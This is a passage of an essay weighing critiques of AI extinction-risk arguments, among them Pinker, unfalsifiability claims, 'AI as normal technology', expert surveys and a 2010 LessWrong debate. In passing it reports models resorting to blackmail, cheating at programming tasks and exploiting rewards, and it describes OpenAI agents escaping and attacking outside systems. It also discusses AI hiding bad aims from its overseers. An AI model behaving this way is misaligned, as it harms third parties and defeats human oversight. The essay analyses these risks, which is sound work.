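Pinker had explained this more fully four years earlier, in essays that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). He defines intelligence there as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy, for example, can be clever if you want to win and stupid if you want to lose. On this definition, there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and he expected engineers to produce "just better and better gadgets".

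Pinker accepts that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise with a measure called g. But he doesn't think anyone can extrapolate g to machines. In Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, he compares g to a magazine's overall rating for cars. A car with a powerful engine may well have a good sound system too, but the rating doesn't explain how engines work, and nobody could use it to design a "supervehicle". He also compares superintelligence to Superman's powers. We can imagine them, and we have machines that fly and machines that see X-rays, but no single technology called "superpower" provides all these abilities.

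Alexander thinks his argument needs no theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will surpass us. He agrees that progress will eventually level off, but sees no reason why it should do so just below human level. In 2022 he and Pinker disagreed about whether larger models would stop making silly mistakes, such as failing to add one trophy to two. Pinker's answer was "Perhaps, though I doubt it". GPT-4 could do the sum, and in 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

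Pinker was wrong about that, and the gadget theory fits recent models poorly. Alexander points out that the models that translate best also tend to be the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in those skills. Pinker could reply that newer models have more computing power and data, much as expensive cars have better parts throughout. But if spending more improves many abilities at once, Alexander doesn't need to show that one mysterious thing called intelligence lies behind them all. He still needs a reason to think that the abilities required to overpower people will improve along with the rest.

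Aaronson asked Pinker to imagine an AI that thinks like Einstein but a thousand times faster. Pinker replied that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so extra speed gains little. There are 2<sup>n</sup> possible theories that are n bits long. A search a thousand times faster can therefore cover theories only about 10 bits longer in the same time, because 2<sup>10</sup> is roughly 1,000. Aaronson answered that this AI would already have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts, so it would not be searching blindly.

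However talented it was, it would still have to wait for particle accelerators and clinical trials. Suppose a fraction e of a project's time goes to experiments that nobody can hurry, and AI makes the thinking s times faster. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (e + (1 − e)/s).

If experiments take up half of a project's time, thinking a thousand times faster only about doubles the project's speed, and if they take up a tenth, the project goes about ten times faster. The need for experiments would slow cures for disease as much as new weapons, so it also counts against the quick benefits that Goertzel and Amodei hope for. But mathematics needs no laboratory, programming needs very little of one, and an AI could do enormous damage with knowledge that people already have.

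Pinker's view of goals is closer to his opponents' than it seems. He says a goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent, so somebody has to build it into a system from outside. This is very nearly the orthogonality thesis. He also mocks the idea that a clever tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination", but Carlsmith and MIRI rely on instrumental convergence, which requires no lust for power. The claim that intelligence is a mechanism doesn't establish how often developers will fail to build in the goals they intended.

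Pinker told Alexander that "We agree on almost everything". Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire written in Rand's voice, reports that both think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. By the same account, though, Alexander would want a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if alignment research fell short. Alexander also wants limits on computing power, while Pinker's safeguards include making companies pay for the harm they cause. Robbins adds that Pinker takes comfort in AI's dependence on chips and electricity that people supply, while Alexander expects people to hand over control of such things.

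Pinker begins his November essay with the ending of "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote in 2025. In that ending, an AI infects almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030 and then sends drones after the survivors. It is easy to find a story this detailed preposterous, as Pinker does, because some of its details are almost certainly wrong. Alexander's estimate that AI has a one in five to one in three chance of wiping out humanity covers every way it could happen, so showing that one story is absurd lowers the estimate very little unless the other scenarios share the same flaw.

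### Whether the theory can be tested

Pinker has also accused people who fear AI of ignoring psychology, the history of technology and "real AI", and of piling "one dubious assumption after another" on top of their first few, in remarks quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu developed a similar complaint into a detailed attack on Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They founded Mechanize, a company that builds AI, and they begin by noting that their critics say their work will destroy the world. Their obvious interest in the answer is a reason to check their argument but not to reject it.

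A theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because a single black swan would refute it. Adding "unless they have a hidden reason not to be" makes the claim unfalsifiable, because it is then compatible with swans of any colour. Barnett and colleagues ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that also makes predictions about weaker systems, so that people can test it without first building a hostile superintelligence.

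Barnett and colleagues think the theory does suggest one such prediction. If current training methods produce alien minds whose aims only happen to look friendly, some of today's models should already show signs of unfriendly aims. Millions of people use these models every day, often giving them new tools and putting them in situations unlike anything in their training. Yet users rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. Models also became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5, as OpenAI found and fixed problems, and Barnett and colleagues count this as further evidence against the theory.

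Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is poor evidence, because developers trained the models to act that way. Barnett and colleagues find this reply much too convenient. They say that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

Both sides have a point here, and a little probability theory shows where they part. The odds that a model's aims are good, after we have seen it behave well, are

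odds before × P(behaves well | good aims) / P(behaves well | bad aims).

Suppose good and bad aims are equally likely at first, and a model with good aims always behaves well. If a model with bad aims would behave well only 10 percent of the time, seeing good behaviour raises the probability of good aims from 50 to 91 percent. If it would behave well 95 percent of the time, the probability rises only to 51 percent. We trust a colleague not to poison us because we have known many colleagues, and hardly any were poisoners. We don't have that experience with AI, so the strength of the evidence from good behaviour depends largely on how well a model with bad aims could hide them. A weak model would presumably hide them badly, so years of good behaviour by weak models are decent evidence about those models. They are poorer evidence about a successor that could hide bad aims well.

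Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence from existing systems. They list six kinds of incident, including a model that resorted to blackmail, models that chose to let a person die in a test scenario, a model that cheated at programming tasks, and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". They think alien drives would look like this. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this behavior is distinctly human, pointing out, for example, that Hitler was a real person.

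That is a good reply to the word "alien", but it proves less than they suggest. The models learned from a vast amount of human writing, which describes cheating, murder and nearly everything else people do. A "human drives" theory could therefore also explain almost anything a model did, which makes it hardly more falsifiable than the theory it is meant to replace. Human drives are not very reassuring either. Tristan, a commenter on the essay, argued that a single human who became superintelligent would also be very dangerous, because that person's preferences would differ from everyone else's.

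Barnett and colleagues answer part of this by saying that the bad behaviour is rare, just as wild antisemitism is rare among people. But unlike people, the millions of copies of an AI model are identical, so a situation that makes one copy behave badly will probably do the same to all of them.

Barnett and colleagues also attack the theory behind the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for having children but produced people who love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution can only adjust genes, which contain none of what a person learns in a lifetime, whereas training adjusts every number in the model. In this respect, they argue, training is more like the way a brain learns. For example, a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very likely condemn it too.

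One commenter replied that developers don't choose those numbers individually. They write a simple rule for scoring the model's answers and another for updating it, and both rules would easily fit into a stretch of DNA. The commenter is right about the rules but leaves out the training data, which contain far more information than a genome and do much to shape the model. So the comparison with evolution is weaker than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. The comparison with upbringing also has a weakness, because a child starts out with a human brain, which MIRI says an AI lacks.

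The charge of unfalsifiability is too sweeping, because some of MIRI's claims can be tested. In *The Problem*, which sets out MIRI's case, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) say that AI will not stop at the human level, and that they would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. If progress stalled for twenty years, they would have been wrong. But Barnett and colleagues mainly object to the claim that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and it is much harder to say what MIRI would accept as evidence against that.

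It is also hard to say what would count as evidence for MIRI's theory. AI systems do exploit badly chosen rewards, and a commenter recalled seeing MIRI or Yudkowsky credited with predicting such failures. But researchers knew about them before MIRI existed. In a 1998 experiment that the commenter cites, researchers rewarded an AI system for riding a simulated bicycle towards a target but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. Everyone in the field would have predicted such failures, so they aren't evidence for MIRI's theory over its rivals.

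Several commenters thought the demand for data was unfair. They argued that if a danger will appear only in very capable systems, we should not expect to see it in weak ones, so people have to reason about it in advance. Reasoning is a legitimate way to learn about the future, but it needs premises about how training works and what it produces, and those premises need evidence.

Barnett and colleagues themselves expect AI to pass through a long middle stage, in which it can resist control in some circumstances but not others, as a company like Microsoft can. They expect people to notice and correct problems during that stage. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was an early test of this claim. It supports them, as it supports Goertzel, because people noticed the problem and the company changed its methods. Yudkowsky and Soares could cite the same incident, because nobody had asked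 the agents to attack anyone. We can't tell from it whether there will be a last warning, or whether anyone will recognise it.

### Probabilities without a basis

Robbins quotes Pinker as calling estimates of doom "moods with decimal points". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make much the same argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They examine the three usual ways of arriving at a probability and conclude that none works here.

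The most familiar way to estimate a risk is inductive, by counting how often something has happened before. An insurer estimates how likely you are to crash your car from the records of many similar drivers. No such record exists for superintelligence, so the estimate depends on what we count instead, and we can't determine from the data which comparison is right. No new technology has ever wiped out humanity, but the record looks much worse if we count the times a much more intelligent species has met a less intelligent one.

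A deductive estimate starts from a well-tested theory. No large asteroid has hit a city in recorded history, but astronomers can still estimate the odds because they know roughly how many asteroids there are and how they move. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has no comparable theory, since the outcome depends on future inventions and on how governments and companies behave. People have tried to make deductive estimates for AI, for instance by assuming that a human-level AI will need about as much computation as the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such assumptions far shakier than the physics of asteroids, and the resulting estimates don't cover whether people would lose control of AI.

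The remaining estimates are the subjective opinions of experts and forecasters. These can be valuable when the people who make them have a record we can check, as weather forecasters do. But being good at predicting elections doesn't show that a forecaster can tell a 1 percent risk from a 0.01 percent one. Checking even a 1 percent estimate takes about 300 similar cases, and we can't collect any for human extinction.

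Estimates of the risk also vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3 percent, while the median forecaster with an outstanding record put it at about 0.4 percent.

Betting works poorly here, though it is often a good way to make people take their estimates seriously. One sceptical commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay offered to bet up to $10,000 against early AI breakthroughs or their supposed consequences. Another pointed out that winning the other side of the bet would be worthless, because by then everyone would be either dead or immensely rich. The sceptic would have to pay first and be repaid later if the world survived, so they discussed $1,000 in 2026 against $2,000 in 2035. The sceptic calculated that investing the money would nearly double it by then, and put the chance of not being repaid for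 ordinary reasons at 25 percent, which meant a repayment of about $2,560 was needed to break even. Almost all of that figure reflects expected investment returns and doubt that a stranger would repay, so the terms of the bet would show very little about the probability of doom.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should base a law on the difference between 3 percent and 5 percent. But their argument applies equally to very low estimates. The same sceptic put the chance that one being will dominate all others within ten years below 0.001 percent, and called this "just a guess". A government that refuses to use any probability still has to decide whether to act. If it does nothing, it is treating the risk as too small to justify acting.

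If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, we don't know the risk, which is different from knowing that it is small. Barnett and colleagues' criticisms, and Thorstad's complaint that people assert a 1 percent chance without evidence, also don't show that the risk is small, even if they are right. An engineer who finds a mistake in a report predicting that a bridge will collapse hasn't shown that the bridge will stand. To show that, the engineer would have to explain what holds it up.

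### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that people will adopt AI slowly, as they have other technologies, and can stay in control throughout as it changes the world. "Normal" here doesn't mean unimportant, since the paper also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a useful product, and getting people and organisations to adopt it. Each step has its own delays. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Delays are longest where mistakes can kill people. They give the example of a program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which seemed accurate in early tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of the cases and gave doctors many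 false alarms.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a dangerous AI could not easily get into a position to do great harm, because companies and regulators would first want to see it work reliably in less important jobs. A system foolish enough to turn the world into paperclips because someone asked for paperclips would fail at much simpler tasks, so nobody would put it in charge of anything. Narayanan and Kapoor would also limit what each system can access, monitor it, and install automatic cut-offs, as engineers do with other complicated machinery.

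If AI systems were given more responsibility only after passing a period of probation, that would be a real reason to feel safer, unlike the criticisms of other people's arguments. But probation protects mainly against incompetent systems. A system that understood what people wanted but had other aims could pass every probation and be given more responsibility.

The events of 2026 support some of their claims and count against others. OpenAI held back a finished model because it did not meet the company's standard, as they would expect of a firm with a reputation to protect. After the July incident, it also turned to monitoring and cut-offs, the kinds of control they recommend. They never denied that methods could improve quickly, so the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't refute them. Their main prediction, that AI will take decades to transform the economy, will take much longer than a year and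 a half to test.

Their account of where the danger comes from has held up less well. If harm depends on adoption, slow adoption gives people time. But the agents that attacked other companies' systems in July were still being tested, so no customer had to adopt them first. They needed only a way out and computers to attack, which were already on the internet. AI companies are also adopting AI much faster than factories adopted electricity in their own research, where the developer is also the user and has few regulators to satisfy. Amodei says this use of AI is the main reason progress sped up so much in 2026. Slow adoption in hospitals would not prevent an intelligence explosion that began inside a laboratory, though it might limit what followed.

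### Distraction from present harms

Some critics care less about whether the argument is right than about how it affects public debate. *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) responds to an OpenAI agent's breach of a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. Korman thinks the real danger is mundane and that the AI companies make it worse by fixating on a coming "machine god". Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. In 2022, Pinker worried that brilliant people would waste their efforts on a vague notion of superintelligence. He thought the real hazards were unemployment, unfair sorting of people and deception, and that each would need its own remedies, as fires and drownings do.

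In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Alexander responds to people who accuse AI companies of talking about extinction in bad faith, whether to make their products sound impressive, to draw attention away from problems such as plagiarism and water use, or to get governments to ban their smaller rivals. He answers that researchers with no ties to the big companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". History supports him on the second point, since I. J. Good was writing about machines that might exterminate humanity in 1959, when there was no AI industry.

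This shows that the companies didn't invent the worry, but a sincere warning can still distract people. Swoboda and colleagues therefore treat the distraction argument as a claim about effects, and as the first section described, they find it valid but poorly supported. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people, those who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which already concerned them more. This is good evidence about how headlines affect readers, but it doesn't show how legislators divide their time or how foundations divide their money, where a gain for one cause may well be a loss for another.

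Even solid evidence that talk of extinction distracts people from other problems would not show that the danger is unreal. A fire alarm can distract a surgeon during an operation, but whether the surgeon should ignore it depends on whether there is a fire. To conclude that people should talk less about extinction, a critic has to show that the attention would do more good elsewhere. That depends partly on how likely extinction is, which the distraction argument can't settle.

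The two concerns also overlap more than the argument suggests. The Medicare breach is a mundane security failure, as Korman says, but it is also the sort of failure that people who fear a loss of control had warned about. A company that learned to keep its agents within their instructions would reduce both dangers.

Swoboda and colleagues examine two other popular arguments of the critics. According to the argument from human frailty, the danger lies in people, who misuse AI or trust it too much, rather than in AI. But a danger that depends on human weakness is still a danger, and human weakness is common. Nuclear weapons are dangerous even though people have to launch them.

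The other argument is that a catastrophe would take many steps, giving people many checkpoints at which to intervene. This one does give a reason to expect safety. With five checkpoints and an independent 50 percent chance of stopping the disaster at each, people would stop it 97 percent of the time. But the checkpoints may not be independent. Suppose there is also a 20 percent chance that a single cause makes all five fail, such as an AI that deceives its overseers throughout or a race that no company dares to leave. The chance of stopping the disaster then drops to about 78 percent, and adding more checkpoints of the same kind could never raise it above 80 percent.

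## How people answer when asked for sources

Sceptics can ask people who believe the research is dangerous to show that it is. In August 2010, an SIAI donor called XiXiDu did this publicly on LessWrong, a forum about rational thinking that Yudkowsky had founded the year before. In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, he asked the institute's supporters whether they had any evidence for their estimates besides "a coherent internal logic". The post drew more than 500 comments, and people who are asked the same question today still give many of the same answers.

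### A donor's question

XiXiDu could follow much of the reasoning on the forum, but he couldn't tell how far to believe it. The case for donating, which he called a castle in the air, combined many uncertain estimates that supported one another, and he saw no sign that any outsider had checked them. He also wondered why people who knew the subject, such as the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the novelist Vernor Vinge, were not using all their influence to warn the world. In the comments he compared the case to an announcement that a new particle collider had a 75 percent chance of destroying the world. He would ask where the number came from, and he would want to hear from experts who had no connection with the person announcing it.

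Yudkowsky replied point by point, although he was busy preparing for a conference and asked other members to supply the links. He referred XiXiDu about half a dozen times to his own debate with the economist Robin Hanson over whether an AI would improve itself explosively, or "go foom". For nanotechnology, he recommended a technical book by Eric Drexler. He explained the lack of peer review by saying that scientists gain no prestige from working through very long arguments by outsiders. As for the well-known people who were not alarmed, he said good reasoning is very rare. XiXiDu had written that he could not judge the claims, and Yudkowsky answered that XiXiDu had not yet read enough to expect to judge them.

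Yudkowsky apologised when he found out that XiXiDu was a donor. He had assumed the post came from someone who wanted an excuse not to help and would find another after any reply. Such people exist, and it is reasonable to spend less time on them, but answering the same question takes the same evidence whether a donor or a hostile stranger asks it.

Another supporter, who had covered more than 3 percent of the institute's costs that year, gave a long list of reasons for donating. The supporter wanted to be saved from death and pain, thought nobody else cared about the big picture, and noted that a small organisation is cheap to help. These are reasons to hope the institute is right, or to fund it if it is. XiXiDu then asked why a dangerous AI was more likely than a friendly one. The supporter said that randomly chosen matter is more likely to form useless clumps than a new laptop, and soon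 afterwards suggested that XiXiDu read the original material.

### "Read the whole body of work"

Goertzel had received the same response, and he described a typical conversation in a comment that XiXiDu later quoted. A supporter of the institute tells Goertzel that a human-level AGI built with OpenCog would almost surely kill everyone. Goertzel asks why. The supporter says that the argument is really complex, but that Goertzel should understand it if he reads LessWrong. Goertzel has read it, so he asks whether anyone has set the argument out formally and systematically. The supporter says nobody has, because the argument is so complex that no one who knows it has had the time.

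Goertzel was describing people who annoyed him, so he may have exaggerated. But in 2012 Muehlhauser, who by then ran the institute, told Goertzel that he too found these referrals to LessWrong very frustrating.

A reading list can be a good answer. A biologist asked for the evidence for evolution will probably recommend a textbook, because the evidence wouldn't fit in a paragraph. XiXiDu had also made mistakes that more reading would have prevented. He thought the institute's case assumed that AI would evolve and grow exponentially. Yudkowsky replied that natural selection had nothing to do with it, and that explosive growth was the conclusion of several arguments, not an assumption.

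But a textbook has chapters and an index, and it tells readers which evidence supports which claim, so they can check the argument. LessWrong had thousands of posts and comments. XiXiDu compared the advice he was getting to being told that the evidence was somewhere around line 10,020,035, give or take a million lines.

In *Ben Goertzel*, a LessWrong thread about Goertzel's essay, one member recommended a short conference paper by Kaj Sotala as a summary of why AGI could threaten humanity's existence. When another member criticised its assumptions, Sotala explained that the paper was about how an AGI might become more powerful than humanity. That corresponds to one of the four ingredients in Goertzel's reconstruction. A reader fully convinced by the paper would still have needed sources for the other three, including the claim that such a system would not respect our right to exist.

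Referring someone to a reading list is evasive when no amount of reading could count against the conclusion. Yudkowsky told XiXiDu that with enough reading, XiXiDu would either come to sense how good the reasoning was, or follow the arguments well enough not to worry about people who casually contradicted them, "or, well, you won't". He didn't mention that a careful reader might understand everything and still disagree, as Hanson did. Hanson had written half of the debate that Yudkowsky kept recommending, and he did not accept the Scary Idea.

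A participant in the *Ben Goertzel* thread offered XiXiDu a better defence, which was that the institute's supporters could be rational in believing the Scary Idea whether or not they could make him understand it. That is true, since a doctor can have good grounds for a diagnosis that the patient can't follow. But the institute also wanted strangers to give it money and researchers to stop building AGI, and it could hardly expect them to act on grounds that only its supporters could see.

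### "Which step do you doubt?"

Several members thought XiXiDu's question was too vague to answer. One said that pointing out a particular gap in a chain of reasoning helps, but telling people to justify themselves doesn't advance the debate. Yudkowsky asked XiXiDu to pick a single point and explain where the existing argument failed.

Asking critics which premise they reject is fair if somebody has written the premises down. Anyone who doubts Chalmers's argument can say which premise is wrong, and Rohin Shah could compare his own figures with Carlsmith's row by row. In 2010 the Scary Idea had no agreed list of steps, so Goertzel had to write one before he could say which steps he doubted. One reader then objected that he had misdescribed the premise about fragile values, while another thought his version matched what the forum had been saying. Critics can't be blamed for failing to pick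 a premise when an argument's supporters disagree about what the premises are.

A person can also doubt a conclusion without strongly objecting to any single step. As the earlier arithmetic showed, several premises can each be probable while the chance that all of them are true is low. If asked which step is false, this person can honestly reply that each is probably true. One commenter asked Yudkowsky whether every step in his argument was so close to certain that all of them together were close to certain too.

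Yudkowsky answered that his positive arguments were short, and that the length came from refuting other people's mistakes. He called most of his claims "antipredictions", meaning claims that sound bold but only deny something unlikely. One example is "My neighbour will not win the lottery next week", which needs no special evidence. He argued that, in the same way, most possible artificial minds would not happen to think at human speed, and most would not be friendly.

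The claim about speed is a good antiprediction, because we have no reason to expect a machine to think exactly as fast as we do. The claim about friendliness is much weaker, because developers do not pick minds at random. An antiprediction can go without a source only if we have no reason to expect the outcome it denies.

### "What would you accept as evidence?"

When XiXiDu doubted that an intelligence could be as far above ours as ours is above a chimpanzee's, another commenter asked what evidence he would accept and offered some examples. Programs in a Netflix contest had found patterns in people's film ratings that made no sense to humans. An evolutionary algorithm had designed a circuit that worked only if it included parts connected to nothing. The chess program Rybka had a rating of 3265, while former world champion Garry Kasparov's rating had peaked at 2851. If the two ratings are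 comparable, the 414-point gap implies an expected score of about 92 percent for Rybka against Kasparov at his best.

This was one of the better answers in the thread because it concerned a definite claim that anybody could check, and because the commenter asked XiXiDu to commit himself before seeing more. The commitment matters because someone whom no evidence could persuade isn't really asking for sources.

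Other commenters then pointed out the limits of these examples. One said that a strong human could still beat the best chess programs if the program started with one pawn fewer, so even a large lead in ability might not be overwhelming. Another described a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. Some compilers also make code faster, and running one on itself produces a faster compiler, but the gains soon stop. Rybka was therefore evidence that machines can surpass people at a task, but not that they can keep improving themselves. The proofs of 2026 are much stronger evidence that machines can surpass people, but like Rybka, they don't show what an AI would do with its abilities.

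Asking "What would you accept?" is an evasion if the person asking never offers any evidence or would refuse to answer the same question. It is hard to say what MIRI would count as evidence against its claim about goals, as the previous section described. Someone who believes the research is dangerous and asks a sceptic this question should be ready to name an observation that would reduce their own worry.

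### "No experiment can exist yet"

XiXiDu wanted experimental evidence. A commenter asked who would be insane enough to experiment with destroying the world, and said that in such a case people have to rely on consistent reasoning well grounded in known physics. Three months later, another commenter on XiXiDu's follow-up post, *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, wrote that there would be no data until the danger had either destroyed us or passed.

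Both were right about the final event, since nobody can fairly ask to see a past extinction before taking the possibility of one seriously. But most of the argument concerns earlier events. Researchers can study whether training gives systems goals that their makers did not intend, whether those systems hide them, and how much each improvement in AI helps to produce the next one. "No experiment can exist" is a fair reply about extinction itself, but a poor one to somebody who asks how we know what training does to a system's goals.

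Being consistent and physically possible doesn't make a scenario likely. A good novel is consistent and may break no law of nature. XiXiDu made this complaint himself when he wrote that a coherent framework built on unsupported inferences is fiction. Physics permits a superintelligence that kills everyone and, as far as anybody knows, one that runs hospitals. Judging which is more likely requires evidence about how people build such systems.

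Yudkowsky also asked XiXiDu whether he had better data, since suspending judgment was "not a realistic policy". He was right that a donor has to decide whether to give, but someone who decides with poor data should still treat the result as uncertain. XiXiDu returned to his collider example and asked what people would think of a prophet of disaster who answered the same way. We don't need a figure of our own to doubt that the collider has a 75 percent chance of destroying the world.

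### Writing the argument down

In November 2010 XiXiDu described what he would accept in *What I would like the SIAI to publish*. He asked for a concise, mathematical account of how the institute had come to put friendly AI first, with its probabilities and the reasoning behind them. The account should compare AI with other threats to humanity, weigh the harm that slower research might do, and explain why most AI scientists disagreed. It should also say how dangerous a very intelligent machine would be without advanced nanotechnology. As models, he pointed to Hanson's estimate of the chance that we live in a simulation and to two economists' account of why it is worth deflecting asteroids.

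A commenter said that such numbers would be rough guesses, and that publishing them would only give opponents something to attack. XiXiDu answered that he wanted formulas with variables, so that people could put in their own values and see the results. He wasn't asking for figures that would survive peer review. A group of LessWrong members in southern California was already working on something similar, a fault tree of the ways humanity could be destroyed.

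Goertzel joined the discussion and predicted that a formal version of the argument would have an extremely uncertain conclusion because its premises were uncertain. He thought it would therefore support neither the Scary Idea nor complacency about AGI.

By the time of the 2012 dialogue, Goertzel was still waiting for a systematic argument that Michael Anissimov, who had long worked for the institute, had promised him. He also recalled a guest lecture that Anna Salamon of SIAI gave in 2010 to a class he taught at Rutgers University. As he remembered it, Salamon told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she said that a mind picked at random would almost certainly be unfriendly. He objected that nobody was proposing to pick one at random, and she replied that there was still some risk, so it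 was better to be safe than sorry.

Goertzel said he had had much the same exchange with at least five other people from the institute or close to it, including Yudkowsky. We have only his side of these conversations. If he remembered them correctly, the last reply changed the subject. Some risk may be a good reason for caution, as in the argument from uncertainty, but it can't justify the words "almost sure".

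He gave the institute three options: withdraw the Scary Idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was a widely shared intuition without such an argument. Muehlhauser replied publicly that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute, and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He planned to write up arguments for whatever he still believed after trying to formalise it, and he wished that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written something like Chalmers's paper ten years earlier.

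Muehlhauser had already made a start. "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", which he wrote with Salamon, mainly claimed that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, a good chance that an intelligence explosion would follow, and a possibility that an uncontrolled explosion would destroy everything we value. Goertzel agreed with nearly all of it, but he complained that the claim about destruction was so hedged as to be "almost obvious", whereas the people he argued with said something far more extreme. Later that month, a member posted a draft summary of the Scary Idea on LessWrong.

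Much longer statements followed. Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Carlsmith made his report public in 2021. In 2025, MIRI set out its case in *The Problem*, and Yudkowsky and Soares published theirs as a book. Goertzel's complaint that he could find no clear written argument is therefore out of date, since someone asked for sources today can name several.

Carlsmith's report also comes close to what XiXiDu wanted, because it lays out a chain of steps to which readers can assign their own probabilities. Carlsmith's low and high figures gave results from about 0.1 percent to about 40 percent, a range that supports neither complacency nor the words "almost sure". Goertzel's prediction has held up well too.

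A narrower version of the complaint still holds, because readers can now find MIRI's reasons easily but can't see how much weight it puts on each. Carlsmith gave each step a figure and reached a modest probability of disaster, while MIRI argues for a very high one without giving its steps figures in the same way. MIRI would say that separate figures invite the Multiple Stage Fallacy, and that may be right, but it would still help to know which of Carlsmith's numbers MIRI would change, and why.

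### What surveys of experts can show

XiXiDu asked why the experts were so calm. Today the same appeal to authority usually comes from people who think the research is dangerous, since they can answer a request for sources by saying that many leading AI researchers are worried.

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The respondents expected superintelligence to arrive less than 30 years after machines reached roughly human-level intelligence. They gave about a one-in-three chance that this would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity.

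AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run larger surveys since 2016. It asks researchers who have published at leading AI conferences and journals when AI will reach human-level abilities, how fast progress will be, and how good or bad the results may be. Its survey had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. In 2026, its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presented the most recent results, from a survey taken in 2024. The subtitle describes the researchers' expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". They answered before the events of 2026, including the Navier–Stokes proof and the escape of OpenAI's agents, so their views may have changed.

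The best known is the 2023 survey that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked researchers how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Among the 1,321 who answered this version of the question, the median was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures. For example, answers of 1, 2, 5, 13 and 60 percent also have a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent.

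According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, newspapers in January 2024 reported that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. That is misleading because the survey question also covered outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power. And 5 percent was the median answer from a group that included people who saw almost no danger and people who expected disaster, so it doesn't show that researchers agree on 5 percent.

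In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts defends the finding by pointing out that it doesn't depend on one question. Everyone who completed the survey answered two differently worded questions about outcomes like extinction, and the project used four wordings in all. Three produced a median of 5 percent, and the fourth produced 10 percent.

The exception was a question about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. That is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all of them together, yet it received the higher median. Different researchers answered the two questions, so they didn't necessarily contradict themselves. Still, changing the wording, or who happened to see it, doubled the median. The answers show that many researchers think the danger is more than negligible, but they vary too much to establish whether its probability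 is 5 percent or 10.

Who is asked matters even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a similar question put to the audience of an event at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, and the mean was 50.5 percent. The paper attributes much of the difference between the audience and the AI researchers to the audience having chosen to attend. It also mentions a change in the wording and the rapid progress of AI since 2023. Self-selection is less of a problem for AI Impacts because it chooses whom to contact, but those people can still decide whether to reply.

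A survey respondent who has published on image recognition knows a great deal about training AI systems, but may never have studied how a powerful system would behave or how governments would respond to it. The answers also aren't independent evidence if most respondents rely on the same few arguments. A survey can't replace those arguments, but it is a good source for the claim that informed people take them seriously.

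That would have answered part of XiXiDu's question in 2010, since he suspected that hardly anyone outside the institute was worried. It gives little support to the Scary Idea, because the typical AI researcher in 2023 thought disaster unlikely. But a 5 percent chance of disaster is still far higher than Price, for instance, would accept.

### What insiders can know

People who work at AI companies have seen things that outsiders have not, so their warnings deserve attention. But their warnings often mix what they have observed with what they predict, and their position gives them much more authority on the observations than on the predictions.

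*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by employees of AI companies, warns that AI may improve too fast to control once it automates AI research. Employees are in a good position to know whether their companies believe they are close to that automation, and some can see how much of the research AI already does. This experience is relevant to the warning, but the warning is still a forecast, because nobody, including them, has watched an AI improve itself beyond human control.

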